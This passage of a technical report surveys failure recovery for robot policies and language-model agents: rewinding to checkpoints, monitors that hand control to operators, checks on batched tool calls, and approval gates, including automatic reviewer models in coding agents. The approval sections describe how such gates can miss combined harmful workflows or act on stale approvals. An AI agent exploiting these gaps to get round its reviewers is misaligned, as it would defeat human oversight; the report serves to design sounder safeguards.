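A different policy can often do better too. In *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), four policies recovered from only 15 to 20% of their own failures on RoboTwin, while other policies recovered from 58 to 70% of those failures. The way cases were selected exaggerates this gap, because each comes from a run the first policy failed, and the benchmark leaves out cases that almost no policy could rescue.

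How hard it is to recover from a failure depends on what has changed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by whether the robot needs to retry, adapt its next action, restore an object's position, or clear an obstacle. On the LIBERO-100 tasks, OpenVLA-OFT recovered from 39.4% of the failures that needed only a retry and from none that required clearing an obstacle. From a normal start, it succeeded 94.5% of the time.

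### Retracing the arm's path

The simplest rewind moves a robot arm back the way it came. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) do this when a probe predicts failure. The arm retraces its last 25 to 150 steps, and the unchanged policy tries again. The system records how far the arm actually moved, because a blocked arm moves less than the policy commanded. It also replays the gripper commands in reverse, so retreating past a grasp opens the gripper.

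With rewinding, success on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The policies without rewinding had the same time limit, and doubling that limit had added only 2.3 to 3.7 points, so the extra time for a second attempt doesn't explain the gains.

Rewinding can also interrupt a run that was going well. If a share F of runs would fail and a share S would succeed, and rewinding rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

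$$cF - bS$$

On the LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time without help, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would do more harm than rescuing every failure would do good. On the long tasks, a setting with a low alarm threshold and long retreats lowered its success rate from 94.7% to 92.8%.

Retracing restores only the arm, and only approximately. A cup that has rolled away stays where it is, and the retreating arm may push it further. (Exact restoration is difficult even in software: restoring a saved simulator state can drift by up to 1 cm, according to *CALVIN-MAX* (2026).)

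### Rewind-IL's checkpoints

Rewind-IL, the system that uses the TIDE score, returns the robot to a meaningful point in the task. Zheng and colleagues prepare such points from demonstrations before the robot runs.

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a video of each demonstration at one frame per second. It marks moments that would make good restarting points, such as just after a grasp.
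2. The system keeps the demonstrations with the most common number of marks, so that the second mark, for example, means the same thing in each. On average, 96% of demonstrations agreed.
3. The policy's encoder turns the marked frames into feature vectors. For each checkpoint, the system keeps the most typical vector as a template.

While the robot works, the system keeps track of where it could return to.

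4. At every step, it computes the cosine similarity between the current features and each template. It stores the joint positions at which each similarity was highest.
5. If a checkpoint's similarity has not improved for 30 steps, or one second, the system counts the checkpoint as passed. A passed checkpoint becomes the return target when it is also the one most similar to the current scene.
6. If TIDE exceeds its threshold, the arms move straight to the target's stored joint positions.
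7. The system clears the action queue and ACT's blend of earlier predictions, and the policy starts again from a new observation.

The target can move backwards as well as forwards. If somebody reopens a drawer the robot has closed, the scene may again look most like the checkpoint from before the robot closed it, and that checkpoint then becomes the target.

*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that rewinds the policy's memory without moving the robot. The method removes the unreliable last part of the history that the model uses to make predictions.

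Zheng and colleagues tested Rewind-IL with ACT on the same six real tasks as TIDE, with 20 runs per condition. In the disturbed runs, an operator nudged objects or reopened drawers until a step visibly failed, then stopped interfering. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Undisturbed: ACT → with Rewind-IL | Disturbed: ACT → with Rewind-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and box | 80 → 90 | 15 → 85 |
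| Pencil and notebook | 70 → 85 | 25 → 80 |
| Box and wrench | 65 → 75 | 15 → 80 |
| Drawers and hammer | 55 → 75 | 20 → 75 |
| Toolbox and knife | 70 → 90 | 15 → 85 |
| Folding a towel | 60 → 65 | 20 → 55 |
| Average | 66.7 → 80.0 | 18.3 → 76.7 |

Without disturbances, Rewind-IL succeeded in 16 more of 120 runs than plain ACT, or between one and four more per task. The gain with disturbances was far larger, partly because the operator kept disturbing the run until something failed and plain ACT had no way to go back. A more telling result is that Rewind-IL succeeded almost as often with disturbances as without them. The results were similar with a flow-matching policy, whose success rate rose from 65.8% to 78.3% without disturbances and from 20.0% to 71.7% with them.

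### The return point mattered more than the detector

Zheng and colleagues then replaced one part of the system at a time. The simpler rewind in the last row moves back only until the TIDE score returns to normal.

| Detector | Where the robot returns | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no return | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE | checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect | checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
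| TIDE | where the score returns to normal | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Under disturbance, changing the detector lowered performance by about 9 points, while changing the return point removed nearly all the benefit. Zheng and colleagues explain that the simpler rewind returns to a point on the same path that led to the failure, where successive chunks may be consistent with each other but follow a bad plan.

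FAIL-Detect also caught most failures, so the test doesn't show that just any detector would work. The test also doesn't rule out simple retracing, which helped in Landeg and Tambe's simulations. In those simulations, the arm always retreated a minimum distance, and nobody had deliberately moved the objects.

Timing made a bigger difference in *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its policy predicts an image of the near future and then the actions that should lead there. Before the task starts, the system generates a series of these images from the undisturbed scene. After a failure, it selects one as the policy's new target, which may be behind or ahead of the robot's current progress. In simulation, the success rate was 12.3 points higher with this method than with predicting a new image from the failed scene. The method succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with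 62.3% when using images the robot had actually seen earlier in the run. But that result relied on knowing when the failure happened. When the system had to detect failures itself, success fell to 64.4%, compared with 56.3% for the original policy.

### When a rewind is not enough

Rewind-IL drives the arms straight to the checkpoint, which was safe in these tests because nothing stood in the way. For cluttered spaces, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the recorded path or using a motion planner. Any safety filter should stay on during the return, since a person may have moved into the space the arm just left.

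If TIDE raises an alarm before the robot passes its first checkpoint, Rewind-IL has no checkpoint to return to, so it continues with the policy's next action. An operator would need a separate fallback for that period, such as pausing the robot.

The objects must also be in a state that allows another attempt. Rewind-IL restores the arms and the policy's memory, but it does not pick up a dropped cup or refill it. Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before a return as future work. Shin and colleagues exclude cases where objects have left the workspace, where there is physical damage, or where the policy never had the necessary skill. The same conditions apply to returning to a checkpoint, because the policy still has to do the rest of the task itself. For their simulated tests, Zheng and colleagues kept only tasks that ACT could already do reasonably well, leaving out one with a 6%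 success rate.

### How AutoIntervene hands over control

A person can restore objects and try something the policy has never learned. AutoIntervene, from Tang and Zhi, compares the policy's proposals with a memory of successful runs to determine when to call an operator.

1. For each moment in the training runs, the memory stores features from three camera images and the next 40 actions.
2. The monitor takes the current images and the first 40 actions of the policy's 100-action chunk. It finds up to 16 stored moments that look similar, judging each by its worst-matching camera.
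3. For each arm, it picks the three moments whose actions are closest to the proposed ones. The average distance for the worse-matched arm becomes the *action risk*.
4. It rejects the proposal if the scene looks too unfamiliar or if the action risk, averaged over five checks, is too high.
5. Two rejections in a row give control to the operator. The policy then keeps making proposals in the background, and two acceptances in a row return control to it.

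While the policy is in control, the search is local. At the start, the monitor finds the best match in each training run and selects the 16 runs that match best. It then searches only a short window of each, and the windows can move forward but never back. Searching the whole memory could match the robot to the wrong moment and make a bad proposal look normal, because two moments can look alike and still require different actions. For example, a gripper just above a box may be about to put something in or may have just done so.

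Once the operator takes over, the search covers the whole memory, so the policy can resume from any phase stored there. The old search windows may no longer cover the robot's place in the task, because the operator may redo an earlier step, finish the current one or skip ahead.

The forward-only windows also help catch a robot that keeps repeating the same mistake. As the robot repeats a failed grasp, the windows move on until they reach the ends of their runs, which the monitor counts as a rejection. When Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that the grasp would fail, the full system called the operator in all ten trials, compared with three when the window updates were switched off.

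AutoIntervene was also tested by moving a box 5 cm while the robot was opening its lid. It handed over and took back control correctly in all ten trials, and raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed ones. A monitor based on *LazyDAgger* (2021), which uses disagreement between the policy and the expert, caught four of the ten failures and interrupted eight of the ten undisturbed trials. AutoIntervene needed both of its scores. It missed every displacement without the image score, and only 56% of its returns to the policy were correct without the action risk score.

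### Training on the corrections

Each handover also produces examples of what to do in a state where the policy struggled. After five successful runs per task, Tang and Zhi add the operator's segments to the training data and retrain the policy. They store each segment separately so that no training example mixes the policy's actions with the operator's. During retraining, they sample old and new data in a two-to-one ratio. They then rebuild the memory, recalibrate the thresholds and begin another round.

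The table shows success rates after two rounds, or three for the last two tasks. The robot ran each task 25 times per method without an operator, so the rates measure how much the policy learned, not how often a handover prevented a failure.

| Task | Initial policy | Ten more full demonstrations | Manual handover | AutoIntervene | Operator time, manual → AutoIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
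| Peg disassembly | 16% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 287 → 127 s |
| Potato transfer | 44% | 64% | 80% | 76% | 74 → 50 s |
| Towel folding | 56% | 68% | 100% | 96% | 145 → 140 s |
| Towel bagging | 24% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 267 → 171 s |
| Lidded box packing | 8% | 60% | 92% | 100% | 247 → 130 s |
| Plant sorting | 24% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 157 → 129 s |
| Towel box packing | 44% | 68% | 60% | 84% | 83 → 112 s |
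| Average of these seven | 30.9% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 180 → 123 s |
| Two-towel box packing | 28% | 52% | not tested | 88% | not reported |
| Towels-and-cable bagging | 8% | 28% | not tested | 48% | not reported |

The ten extra demonstrations took an average of 466 s per task, almost four times as long as AutoIntervene's corrections, and helped less. Tang and Zhi suggest that manual handover did worse than AutoIntervene because operators often kept control after the robot had recovered, which added examples of things the policy could already do.

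Corrections can also make a policy worse at its normal work. *FailPoint-X* trained π0.5 on 2,320 human recoveries, which raised its recovery rate on new failures from 22.2% to 51.9%. The gain came from the recoveries, since the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations gave only 22.5%. But success from a normal start fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the policy had learned the operator's slower movements and often ran out of time. Training on an equal mix of recoveries and demonstrations gave a 45.3% recovery rate and 27.5% success from a normal start. AutoIntervene also keeps old data in its training mix, and its policies improved from normal starts, although the tasks and robots differ too much to attribute this to the mix alone.

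A person can also teach the robot to rewind. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current step, and the run ends there. The policy learns from both parts. Getting back to a familiar state usually takes less precision than finishing the step, so the policy can learn it from fewer examples. After training on five hours of data, the policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours to reach 75.0% on a similar task, though with a different robot.

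When training a humanoid, *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human interventions can be suboptimal and estimates which parts of them helped. Gao and colleagues recommend recording the policy's proposed action and the executed action separately, along with the reason for the takeover. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers shared control as an alternative to a full takeover. Separate records are especially important there because the operator's input adjusts the policy's motion, so the executed action comes from both.

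### Time, attention and lasting effects

A rewind takes time because the robot has to move back and repeat the lost work. A 50-step retreat takes 2.5 s at 20 Hz, and the robot may then have to repeat a whole grasp. Human recoveries in *FailPoint-X* took a median of 15.9 s, and a tenth of them took more than 37 s. These times start once the operator is in control.

In AutoIntervene's tests, the operator was at a pair of arms that copied the robot's movements, so the handover needed no repositioning. Someone called from another job would need longer to understand the scene, and the robot would have to hold still safely in the meantime. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) includes this delay in its measure of the operator's burden:

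$$B = n\,(L + I)$$

Here n is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching control to the person and back, and I is the average time in control. If switching takes 10 s, three 5-second corrections take 45 s in total, while one 15-second correction takes 25 s. AutoIntervene's average of 123 s per task counts only the time in control, not the time an operator spends waiting for a call, which may be most of a shift.

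An automated helper could reduce this burden. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent that takes over from the policy and runs control programs it developed in simulation. Over three rounds of retraining, the share of attempts that needed the agent fell from 57.7% to 33.4%. The success rate also rose, which matters because Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions don't mean improvement if failures increase.

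Rewinding doesn't need a person's attention, so it makes sense as a first response when the way back is clear and the objects are still usable. Repeating it may achieve little if the policy makes the same mistake each time. When Landeg and Tambe varied the limit from one to five retreats per run, π0.5's success rate changed by only 0.6 points. By comparison, if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. It would be sensible to call a person after one or two failed retries, or immediately if something has spilled, broken or left the robot's reach.

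Neither returning to an earlier state nor handing control to a person can reverse every physical effect. Rewinding the robot's movements cannot put spilled water back into a glass, and a person may be able to wipe it up but cannot undo the damage to a laptop underneath. The robot therefore needs a check before it takes actions that could have irreversible effects.

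## Checking outcomes inside a batch of tool calls

When a language-model agent writes several tool calls at once, the software that runs them can check each result before starting the next call. This can take much less computation than having the agent reason again after every call. The hard part is deciding which results should stop the batch.

### One call per turn or several

An agent that makes one call per turn has to read its whole history again before every call. *ChunkAct* gives the number of input tokens for a task with T single calls as

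$$N = T c_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{T-2}(T-1-s)\,\ell_s$$

where c₀ is the length of the initial instructions and ℓ_s is the length of call s together with its result. The second term grows with the square of T. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each call with its result takes 200, an agent reads 78,000 tokens over 20 single calls but only 14,000 over four batches of five. It also reasons four times instead of 20.

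The risk in a batch depends on whether later calls need earlier results. *ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes four cases:

- The later call needs a value that only the earlier one can supply, such as a customer's ID number.
- The later call needs something that the earlier one creates or changes, such as a file that must exist before the agent can edit it.
- The calls often appear in a certain order, but each would work without the other.
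- The calls have nothing to do with each other.

Only the first two cases require calls to run in order. Calls in the other cases can run in parallel, and the results of independent calls can be checked against one another. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a tool failed to read a PDF about university tuition fees and returned a made-up answer. An agent making single calls accepted it, but an agent making parallel calls got several made-up answers that disagreed, so it searched again and found the right figure.

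Developers usually decide how a batch runs. Anthropic's developer guide *Parallel tool use* explains that they can run Claude's calls together or in sequence, and suggests running them in sequence for tools that change something. Claude normally puts dependent calls in separate turns. If it batches them by mistake, Anthropic recommends returning the error message so that Claude can repeat the call later. This works only if the premature call fails, because a call that succeeds with out-of-date information produces no error.

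Software can also work out the order itself. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a call can refer to the result of an earlier call in the same turn. The software follows these references, keeps conflicting reads and writes in order, and runs everything else in parallel. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. This takes four calls, but the Google lookup can run alongside the Instagram one. If each call takes a second, the answer arrives after three seconds instead of four.

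Running tool calls in the right order does not guarantee the right result. In the office example from the start of this report, a reference could pass the address from the customer lookup to the email even if the lookup had returned the wrong person.

### How EOCV checks each result

Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, propose expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV), which makes the agent write down what it expects to happen.

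1. The agent writes up to five actions in one turn, with a short description of the expected result beside each.
2. The software runs the first action and compares the real result with the description.
3. If they match, the next action runs without another call to the agent.
4. If they don't match, the software discards the rest of the batch, and the agent plans again from the latest observation.

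For text, a small model turns the description and the result into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be above 0.6. For images, a vision-language model judges whether the picture fits the description. (VLA-Corrector makes a similar comparison on a robot, using predicted visual features instead of words.)

In one example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent tried to put a glass cup into an oven and expected the cup to move there, but the reply was that the oven wasn't open. Without checks, the rest of the batch still ran, so the agent switched on the oven, waited and inspected it while the cup was still outside. With EOCV, the mismatch stopped the batch, and the agent opened the oven before trying again.

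Some actions have no predictable result. An agent opens a drawer because it does not know what is inside, so a written expectation would be a guess. EOCV therefore runs such information-seeking actions without a check. It drops any later action in the batch that isn't also information-seeking, because the agent wrote that action before seeing what the search found. In one household task, an agent searched two drawers in a single batch, found a watch in the second, and picked it up in a new model call. These five actions took two model calls instead of five.

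In the office example, this rule would matter more than the comparison. The software would run the customer lookup and the contract step but drop the price change, the deletion and the email. The agent would have to write those three calls again after reading the results.

### Nearly the same scores with fewer tokens

Zhu and colleagues compared EOCV with single actions and with unchecked batches. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over two or three models per benchmark. The token figures are weighted by price and are relative to single actions.

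| Benchmark | Single actions | Unchecked batches | EOCV | Tokens, unchecked | Tokens, EOCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 57% | 65% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks in text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 41% | 69% |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks with images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 38% | 71% |

EOCV thus recovered nearly all the performance that unchecked batches lost, and used 29 to 35% fewer weighted tokens than single actions. On ALFWorld, two models running on local hardware also finished in 59% of the time that single actions took.

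A further test on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2 shows where the savings came from.

| Version | Score | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 94.8 | 3.79 million |
| EOCV | 94.8 | 2.45 million |
| EOCV without the exception for information-seeking actions | 94.8 | 3.96 million |
| No expectations; the batch ends after the first action that isn't information-seeking | 94.8 | 3.23 million |
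| Unchecked batches | 90.3 | 1.73 million |

Writing and checking an expectation for every action cost more than single calls. The fourth version made no comparisons, yet it kept the full score and achieved about 40% of EOCV's saving. A developer could start with this simpler rule and add expectations only if the extra saving is worth the extra work.

The comparison was very reliable on text. It made no mistakes on 300 hand-labelled pairs from ALFWorld and few on ScienceWorld. Both environments return short stock sentences, though, and a long log or web page would probably be harder to predict. The comparison was less reliable on images. On EB-Habitat, the vision-language model was right in 202 of 232 cases where the action had failed, but in only 44 of 68 where it had succeeded. It classified only 29% of the checked results as matching the prediction, so most checks ended the batch.

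A matching result also doesn't mean the plan is sensible. If an agent expects to delete a file and the file disappears, the check passes even if the agent chose the wrong file. Zhu and colleagues warn that EOCV checks an action only after it has run, so replanning cannot fix an irreversible error. In the office example, detecting a mismatch after the price change could still prevent the deletion and the email, but detecting one after the email would be too late to stop it.

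### Are error messages enough?

A simpler approach is to run the batch until a call reports an error. Zhu and colleagues tested this with one model on each text benchmark. EOCV scored higher than this approach by 3.73 points on ALFWorld (five of 134 tasks) and 5.21 points on ScienceWorld, but it used more tokens. Some of the gain may come from dropping actions after a search, because the written expectations were not the only difference between the two approaches.

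Otani and colleagues found that checking only for failed calls was enough for a different kind of work, answering questions by searching databases or Wikipedia. One version of their agents planned a single call at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a call failed, usually because it returned nothing useful. They tested four models on about 3,000 questions, three times each. Neither version was consistently more accurate, but complete plans typically needed a half to a third as many tokens. The table includes the largest difference in each direction.

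| Model and question set | Complete plan | One call at a time | Input tokens, one call at a time relative to complete plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6× |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WebQSP | 75.1% | 72.9% | 3.2× |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5× |
| Qwen3-235B, multi-part HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4× |

Gemini 3 Flash did worse with single calls partly because it kept repeating them. On the multi-part HotpotQA questions, it repeated an identical call at least once in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it wrote complete plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan the rest of the task encourages the model to change its approach instead of repeating the same search. More frequent feedback therefore doesn't always help an agent recover.

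These results don't contradict EOCV's, because the tasks differ. A failed search changes nothing and an empty result is easy to recognise, whereas an agent in a simulated laboratory can heat an empty oven without getting an error message. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and expect single calls to remain useful when an agent has to explore. Even in data tasks, a search that returns the wrong record would not trigger a new plan.

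### Deciding where a batch should end

An agent can also learn to end a batch where it will need new information. In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tried rewarding agents only for completing tasks, but the agents either went back to single actions or wrote batches that were too long. Their method, SPACE, divides successful runs into subtasks and trains the agent to end its batches where the subtasks end. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, SPACE's success rate was 7.0 to 31.3% higher than that of the best alternative in each test, with up to 78.9% fewer model calls. However, only an invalid action interrupts a batch, so the remaining actions still run after a valid action has a surprising result.

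The best batch size may also change during a task. Lin and colleagues had a research agent make three calls per turn at first, then two after 25 turns and one after 50. This improved accuracy by 6% compared with making three calls every turn. This may be because early searches can cover separate leads, while later ones depend more on what the agent has found.

*Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement in which the agent can, between actions, approve the next one, reject the rest of the batch or ask for a reset. The batch also stops automatically after certain events, such as one that contradicts the agent's model of its environment. Asking the agent after every action loses some of the time that batching saves, but lets the agent judge results that no fixed rule covers.

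### ChunkAct: returning control only after a failure

*ChunkAct* puts the checks into the program that carries out the batch. A robot agent often made a separate model call for each step of a routine, even when the next step was obvious. *ChunkAct* therefore turns the agent's notes from earlier tasks into programs, such as one that moves an object and another that operates drawers and switches.

1. The language-model planner identifies the target in the camera image and starts a program with one call.
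2. The program runs its stages in order and checks each before starting the next.
3. If a stage fails and the program's own retries don't help, the program returns a *typed error*, a code for what went wrong, with a log, the robot's state and new images.
4. The planner identifies the target again, repeats part of the task or takes over with individual commands.

The error code gives the planner much more detail than "failed" would. One code means that the object slipped while the robot was carrying it, and another means that the object under the gripper is more than 5 cm from the spot the planner chose. In one run, a can slipped on the way to a basket, and the planner found it in the new images and restarted the program, which finished the task.

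The developers tested this on LIBERO-Pro, which changes the instructions or swaps the positions of objects in LIBERO tasks. *ChunkAct* succeeded in 83.8% of episodes with an average of 8.3 planner calls. An agent that used the same planner, robot policy and notes but gave one command at a time succeeded in 78.8%, with an average of 24.2 calls. The programs alone, with no planner to respond to errors, succeeded in 57.5%. Adding a planner with its reasoning switched off raised this to 80.0%, so even a fairly simple response to failures helped a great deal.

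The planner can respond only to failures that the program detects. Several of *ChunkAct*'s error codes also depend on the simulator reporting whether the task is complete, and a robot in a real kitchen would need another way to check this.

### Batches of clicks and keystrokes

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. In one batch, it might click a field, type a name and press Enter before the next screenshot. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested batching on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% both with batches and when it had to take a screenshot after every action. Batching cut the average time from 183 to 127 seconds.

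Results for Kimi K3 were mixed. At its highest reasoning setting, batching raised the score from 85.6 to 89.6% and cut the time from 606 to 444 s. One setting lower, batching lowered the score from 81.6 to 79.6% and increased the time from 305 to 358 s. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. Kimi could also put several clicks into one call in the unbatched version, so its comparison is less clear than Astra's.

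A screenshot can also come too early to show an action's result. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returned a screenshot within 28 ms of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds. With this connection, Astra's average task time at a low reasoning setting rose from 89.5 to 99.0 s. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot from before the window appeared, and 5.8 s later asked for another. A check like EOCV's could mistake a delay in the window's appearance for a failure and discard a good batch.

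*WaitLens* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. After each action, a vision-language model checks a series of screenshots to see whether the screen is ready. The agent receives a screenshot as soon as the screen is ready, or when the original waiting time runs out. Better screen information could prevent many errors. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to information that was out of date, did not exist on the screen or referred to the wrong target. One phone agent tried to tap item 70 when its tool had found only 66 items.

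### When the screen changes before the click arrives

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, study screens that keep changing while an agent decides. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
- **Stale:** the agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it but wrong when it reaches the application.
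- **Late:** the action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

Researchers ran the same tasks in three ways to separate slow responses from outdated ones. In the paused version, the screen waits for the agent. In the replay version, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that suited the original screen still counts. In the live version, the action must suit the screen at the moment it arrives. An agent that had to click a moving balloon succeeded every time in the first two versions but never in the live one, because it clicked before the deadline but at the balloon's earlier position.

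Chen and Wang compared keeping the original action, updating only its position or text from a newer screenshot, and discarding it and asking the model again. The table gives successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
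| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, asking the model again cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, because the balloon moved too far during the second call. Asking again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. An update took about a millisecond, while asking again added up to 6.1 s.

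Updating the action works only if the decision behind it still holds. When a trading signal reversed, updating where to click was not enough because the agent needed to make a new decision. The updates were also specific to each task, and a general system would have to identify which part of an action had become outdated.

Chen and Wang's tests used single actions. In a batch of five clicks, the last happens after the other four, so its target has the most time to move. If the agent stored a description of each target as well as its position, the software could find the target again just before clicking.

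## Approving tool calls one by one or as a batch

Unlike EOCV's checks, an approval gate acts before a call runs, so it can stop an email from going out. The main design question is how many calls one decision should cover. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that request approval for each tool call, for a group of related operations, or for a whole plan.

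### What the reviewer knows

Suppose a coding agent issues five calls in one turn to read a configuration file, edit it, run the project's tests, delete an old branch (a separate line of work in the code's history) and email the team that everything is finished. The software runs the calls in order. The table shows what a reviewer can see when deciding on each call.

| Call | Whole batch approved at the start | Each call approved just before it runs | Only risky calls approved |
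|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | file name | file name | no question |
| Edit it | proposed change | proposed change and current file | no question |
| Run the tests | command | command and edited file | no question |
| Delete the branch | branch name | branch name and test results | branch name and test results |
| Send the email | text | text and all earlier results | text and all earlier results |
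| Number of decisions | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The batch reviewer approves an email saying the tests passed before they have run, but can leave after one answer. If the tests take ten minutes, the per-call reviewer answers three questions, waits, and then answers two more.

Reviewing the calls together can also reveal harmful combinations. Exporting customer records and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but emailing the records to the supplier may not be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an approval prompt showing only the pending call hides such combined effects. It proposes showing the reviewer the likely consequences, based on a trusted record of what the tools did rather than the agent's own account.

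If the agent asks only about risky calls, the reviewer gets the same information about the deletion and the email as with per-call approval, but answers three fewer questions. This approach depends on sorting the calls correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting them by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Neither is always obvious. For example, tests run the code the agent has just changed, which might write to a real database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts sending email as recoverable, so the agent may send it and notify the user. That suits a draft or a delayed message, but not an email that somebody has already read.

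A reviewer could also approve the batch with a condition, such as "delete the branch and send the email only if the tests pass". The software must then check the condition immediately before each call, because an approval can become stale just as an action can. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested bank transfers that a reviewer had approved on the condition that enough money remained in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the framework under test still made all four approved transfers with each of three models.

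### Automatic review in coding agents

People who see too many approval prompts stop reading them closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI now both let a second model do much of the reviewing.

In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user approves most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Claude Code Auto Mode* adds that the classifier does not review read-only actions or edits in the working directory. In the example, it would therefore probably review only the test command, the deletion and the email.

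OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and it can ask for approval to go beyond those limits. The user answers these requests by default, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate reviewer agent can answer them instead, without changing the sandbox. The read, the edit and the tests could run inside the sandbox, while the email would need network access and trigger a request.

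OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than in manual mode, and that the automatic reviewer approves around 99% of requests. The approval rate doesn't show how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore tested safety separately, using some synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review.

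Automatic gates can also help agents complete ordinary tasks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a company's policy into rules and questions that software checks before selected calls. On simulated telecom support tasks, all eight agents tested succeeded more often with the gate. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, as with robot monitors.

### What should happen after a refusal

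If the reviewer refuses to let the agent delete the branch, the *runtime* (the software that carries out the agent's calls) should still return a result for each of the five calls.

| Call | Result for the agent |
|---|---|
| Read the file | finished, with the contents |
| Edit it | finished; the change is still in place |
| Run the tests | finished, with the test results |
| Delete the branch | refused, with the reviewer's reason |
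| Send the email | cancelled before it started, because it reports the deletion |

Without the first three results, the agent might repeat work. It also needs to be told that the refusal did not undo the edit. If someone cancels a call that is already running, the runtime should mark the call's effect as unknown until a check shows what happened.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that does much of this.

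1. For each call in the turn, a set of rules returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny".
2. A person answers the prompts.
3. The runtime carries out all the allowed calls, in parallel where possible.
4. The agent gets a result for every call. After a refusal, the result tells it not to attempt the same thing another way.
5. A log records the decision on every call, and the start and end of each call that ran.

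Agentao requests every approval before it runs any of the calls, so the reviewer sees no more results with five separate prompts than with one for the whole batch. The published procedure also has no step for cancelling dependent calls. If the reviewer refused the edit but allowed the rest, the tests, the deletion and the email would still go ahead. Jin and colleagues provide case studies but no measurements.

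While a runtime waits for a decision, it also has to keep track of which call the decision applies to. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes saving the exact call and its arguments, then running the saved version after approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a system that also saves the evidence the reviewer saw and enforces the decision when the effect becomes permanent.

### Cancelling and replacing the remaining calls

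*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a running program a reviewer should be able to change. The reviewer is a language model that looks at the program between tool calls. It can keep the program, edit the data in the next call or replace everything that has not yet run. In the file tasks, most versions of the replacement option cancelled both the pending call and later calls from the same turn. The agent received a cancellation receipt for these calls and then continued planning.

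The table shows how many tasks succeeded. A reviewer with permission to replace the program could also choose either of the smaller options.

| Tasks | Keep only | May edit the next call | May replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reasoning reviewer | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks | 85 | 86 | 87 |
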